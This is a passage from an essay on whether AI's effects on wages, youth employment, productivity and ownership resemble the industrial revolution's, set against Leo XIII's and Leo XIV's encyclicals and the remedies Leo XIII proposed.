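The dates also complicate Leo XIV's comparison. By 1891 British wages had been rising for about fifty years, so Leo XIII was not writing during Engels' pause. He had other reasons for concern, since much of Europe industrialised later than Britain and rising average wages did not help miners who were too injured to work.

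### The dispute over Allen's figures

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts accepts that living standards lagged behind output, but thinks Allen exaggerated the gap. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), he puts the growth of output per worker from 1780 to 1840 at 38% or 39%. He also points out that Allen's own index of living costs implies wages grew by 18%, not 12%. Output per worker would then have grown about twice as fast as wages, rather than almost four times as fast. Two rival estimates put wage growth at 35% and 46.5%. The first would close most of the gap and the second would reverse it, but neither Allen nor Crafts finds the second convincing.

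Their more important disagreement is about who received the gains. Crafts argues that labour's share of national income depends on what wages cost employers relative to the price of what the economy produces. Suppose a mill pays a spinner ten shillings a week, and the price of yarn halves while bread and rent stay the same. The spinner can buy no more bread, but the mill must sell twice as much yarn to pay her. Measured this way, labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Profits also took a larger share, at the expense of landowners. Some of the benefit of cheap cotton went to foreign customers, since the price of British exports fell sharply relative to imports.

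Crafts uses the right measure of wages for this purpose, and his output data are newer. But Allen had also calculated labour's share of income in the prices of the time, which avoids having to choose a price index, and still found that it fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. The safest conclusion is that workers' living standards lagged behind output for decades, but whether owners gained at workers' expense is still disputed.

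Crafts also gives a reason why wages might do better this time. Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, about three times its earlier rate, and in earlier centuries growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter. The populations of most rich countries now grow much more slowly. Crafts concludes that economists looking for a precedent for technology cutting labour's share of income "must look elsewhere". If he is right and AI does cut that share, AI will have been worse for workers in this respect than the industrial revolution was.

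### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The most closely watched evidence on AI and jobs comes from data from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared workers of the same age across the groups.

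Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore employed 19% fewer young workers than they would have if they had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% fewer a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

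Employment of young people fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more, and base pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to help them do tasks themselves. One possible reason young people were affected is that AI is good at the written-down knowledge that graduates bring from university, and worse at what people learn on the job.

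Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT, and national surveys find a smaller divergence. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs halves the difference. With further adjustments for interest rates and remote work, it is no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may be hurting graduates, or AI may be hurting them because it replaces what they learned.

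If AI is reducing the number of junior jobs, it harms young people differently from the early factories, which matters for Leo XIV's comparison. Mill owners overworked the children they employed, whereas a firm that gives junior work to AI has no contact with the young people it might have hired.

### Studies that find little effect

A Danish study provides a more direct test because it identifies which workers use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They matched the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2% in either direction,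 even among people who used chatbots every day.

The Danish researchers also found fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, as in the United States. But the decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, which weakens the case that AI caused it. AI could still be responsible if firms stopped hiring because they were losing customers to competitors that use it, or because they expected to automate soon. The data also end before AI agents could reliably do long tasks without supervision.

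The Danish study gives little support to the claim that AI makes jobs worse. Workers reported saving time and enjoying their jobs more, especially where employers encouraged use of the tools, and some took on new tasks such as checking what a chatbot had written. However, these are self-reports from office workers, and they do not cover the warehouse staff and drivers whose managers use software to set their pace.

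*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a national household survey to examine whether US graduates of 2026 had unusual trouble finding work. Because unemployment always rises in summer, when new graduates start looking, it compares June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. It finds no significant increase in unemployment, even when it counts graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one.

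That result is compatible with the payroll data. A graduate who hoped to become an analyst and now serves coffee is missing from the exposed occupation but does not count as unemployed. The payroll data are also compatible with broader measures. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix of occupations across the American workforce was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so their employment in exposed occupations could fall considerably without changing the national mix much.

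On present evidence, AI has not displaced workers across a whole economy, but it may well be making it harder for young people to start certain careers.

### Output and productivity

The productivity figures are no more conclusive. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, according to the economist Chad Syverson in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026). He thinks AI may be contributing but doubts that it started the acceleration, because AI investment was still small at the time. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far.

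The latest headline productivity figures can mislead. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate, which is how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year. The increase over the whole year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Output per hour can also rise because firms work their staff and machines harder. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a measure that removes this effect and counts capital as well as labour. That measure grew by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

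Syverson suggests why a useful technology might not show up in productivity figures for years. A firm that adopts AI has to retrain people and redesign how they work. Accountants record the cost of this but not the value of the better organisation it creates, so productivity looks lower than it is. Later the firm benefits from this uncounted asset, and productivity looks higher than it is. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. The explanation is plausible, but it also lets an optimist treat weak figures as a sign of strong ones to come. With earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for more than a decade.

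Steam was also slow to raise productivity. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, yet British output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year over the next six decades, and Crafts dates the real age of steam to after 1830. Productivity data from AI's first four years are therefore not enough to judge whether it is a revolution or a disappointment.

### Owners, power and delay

Investors have gained from AI much sooner than most workers. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what American output would have been without the boom. Building data centres has raised output by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. The rise in share prices, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%. This fits the claim that owners gain first, but share prices depend on investors' forecasts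 of future profits, which can be wrong. Furman warns that if the stock market gains disappear, much of the extra growth could disappear too.

The concentration of power is easier to establish. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, up from $97 billion in 2020. He expects the figure to pass $800 billion in 2026. The projected construction would take up a larger share of the American economy than building the canals or the railways did. The companies increasingly rely on outside lenders and investors, who share the financial risk but do not gain a say in what the AI does.

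Economic power was less concentrated in early industrial Britain than it is in AI today. Allen notes that before 1860 most profits went to unincorporated businesses, and railways were the main large corporations. A mill owner could dominate a town but not an industry. In this respect, AI looks more like the economy Pius XI described in 1931, in which a few people controlled credit, than like Britain in 1800.

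Measured in years, institutions have responded faster to AI than they did to the industrial revolution. Sixty-four years passed between Watt's patent and the British law of 1833 that limited children's hours in textile mills, and Leo XIII's encyclical came another fifty-eight years later. Leo XIV signed *Magnifica humanitas* three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, though a speech or an encyclical takes much less time to produce than a system of inspections. But the speed of the response matters relative to the speed of the technology. If AI's abilities double several times a year, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate may regulate systems that nobody uses any more.

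### Normal technology or something faster?

Critics reject the comparison for opposite reasons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". They expect it to be as important as electricity but to change society over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly even when inventions come quickly. They think talk of sudden upheaval is misleading and that there will be time to adjust.

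Electric motors are the usual precedent for AI. According to written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2026), factories before electricity were laid out around one large engine, with belts carrying its power to every machine. Electricity made a better layout possible, but only for owners willing to redesign the building. AI use seems to be following a similar course. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly, but that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

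Others think the industrial revolution is too small a comparison. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Unemployment has not reached the level Amodei predicted, but his five-year window runs until 2030. According to Fairlie and Wu, OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that AI has so far displaced fewer workers than he expected.

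Speed matters because economies need time to move people from one kind of work to another. Syverson says past technologies of this importance raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, and that economies easily absorbed the effect on jobs. He thinks productivity growth of 5% to 10% a year might be too fast to absorb. At 7% a year, output per worker would grow as much in five years as it did in Britain between 1780 and 1840, according to Crafts's figures.

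The two sides disagree partly about whether AI can do the adapting itself. A factory owner in 1900 needed architects, builders and years of experiment to benefit from electric motors. If an AI agent can rewrite a firm's software, retrain its staff and reorganise its paperwork, much of that delay disappears. But a hospital must still satisfy its regulator and insurer, and patients may want a human doctor however good the program is. The history of electricity is therefore a better guide to how quickly hospitals will benefit from AI than to how quickly software companies will.

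Another argument is that AI replaces thought, whereas steam replaced muscle. In the nineteenth century, people who lost physical work could eventually move to jobs that needed judgement or conversation. If machines can do those jobs too, it is unclear what work people would move to next. The contrast is somewhat overstated, since spinning and weaving machines also replaced skill. Syverson adds that when productivity rises, prices fall, people buy more, and new products create new jobs. Workers can also move to industries where productivity grows slowly, as they once moved from farms to factories and then to services.

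Economists can go further and argue that people will always have something useful to do. Even if machines are better at everything, it is most efficient to use them where their advantage is greatest and leave other tasks to people. But those tasks may not pay enough to live on. If a program can translate a page for a cent, a translator competing with it cannot charge much more, however well she translates.

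### Which of Leo XIII's remedies would still work?

Leo XIII relied on a just wage, workers' associations, wider ownership and protection by the state. How much these remedies would help now depends a good deal on which forecast about AI is right. If AI spreads slowly, employers will still need most people, and the problems will resemble those of 1891. But if it soon does most work more cheaply than people can, many employers will no longer need workers.

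In the slow case, a just wage stops firms from using the threat of automation to push pay below what people need, but it doesn't address the harm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, which is in hiring rather than pay. In the fast case, it could lead employers to replace workers. If a machine can do a job for the equivalent of $9 an hour and the law requires paying a person $15, the employer has a reason to buy the machine. Leo XIII's premise that everyone has a right to what life requires would still hold, but wages could no longer be the main way to honour that right.

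A union's bargaining power depends on the employer's need for its workers. *Two popes, two industrial revolutions* (Schneider, 2026) points to workers from Hollywood to Nairobi who are already fighting over how AI changes their jobs. A film studio that still needs writers has to listen to them. A union has less reason to fight for people its industry never hired, and it might protect its members by agreeing to cut recruitment. If a firm could run without staff, a strike would not disrupt it. Workers' associations could still help in ways Leo XIII valued, by running insurance funds and finding members work, and their members would still have votes.

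Wider ownership becomes more valuable as machines do more of the work. If labour's share of a country's income falls from 60% to 40% while total income stays the same, a family that lives only on an average wage loses a third of its income, while a family that also owns an average share of the country's capital loses nothing. Leo XIII imagined labourers becoming owners by saving part of their pay to buy land, but people who lose their jobs to machines have no wage to save from. Ownership would therefore have to spread before the jobs went, or governments would have to give people a stake, for instance through a public investment fund.

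Schneider, who campaigns for cooperative technology platforms, describes some early attempts at shared ownership in AI. The American farmers' cooperative Land O'Lakes has built AI tools from data its members own together, and European research institutions jointly own Transkribus, which transcribes historical documents. In Switzerland, some developers of Apertus, a model with fully documented designs and data, have set up a cooperative that lets users own their interface to the model.

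These examples fit Leo XIII's hopes, but they are small. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion, far more than most cooperatives can afford. They can own data, applications and smaller models, but would have to rent the rest. Pension funds could instead buy shares in the large companies. This would give workers income but little control, and would expose their savings to the fall in share prices that worries Furman.

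State protection is the most adaptable of the four. In the slow case, governments can limit surveillance at work, pay for retraining and subsidise a young person's first job. In the fast case, they would have to support much of the population. Leo XIII wanted the state to help without absorbing the family, but people who depend on the state for their whole income have little independence from it. He also warned against draining private property through taxation, but a government that had financed its pensions from taxes on wages would need to tax profits or capital much more heavily, just as more people needed its help.

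This is even harder across borders. If AI replaces call-centre workers in Manila, much of the profit may go to companies in California, which the Philippine government cannot easily tax. Leo XIII wrote about a state with authority over both the employer and the worker, but for many of the people Leo XIV worries about, no single government has authority over both.
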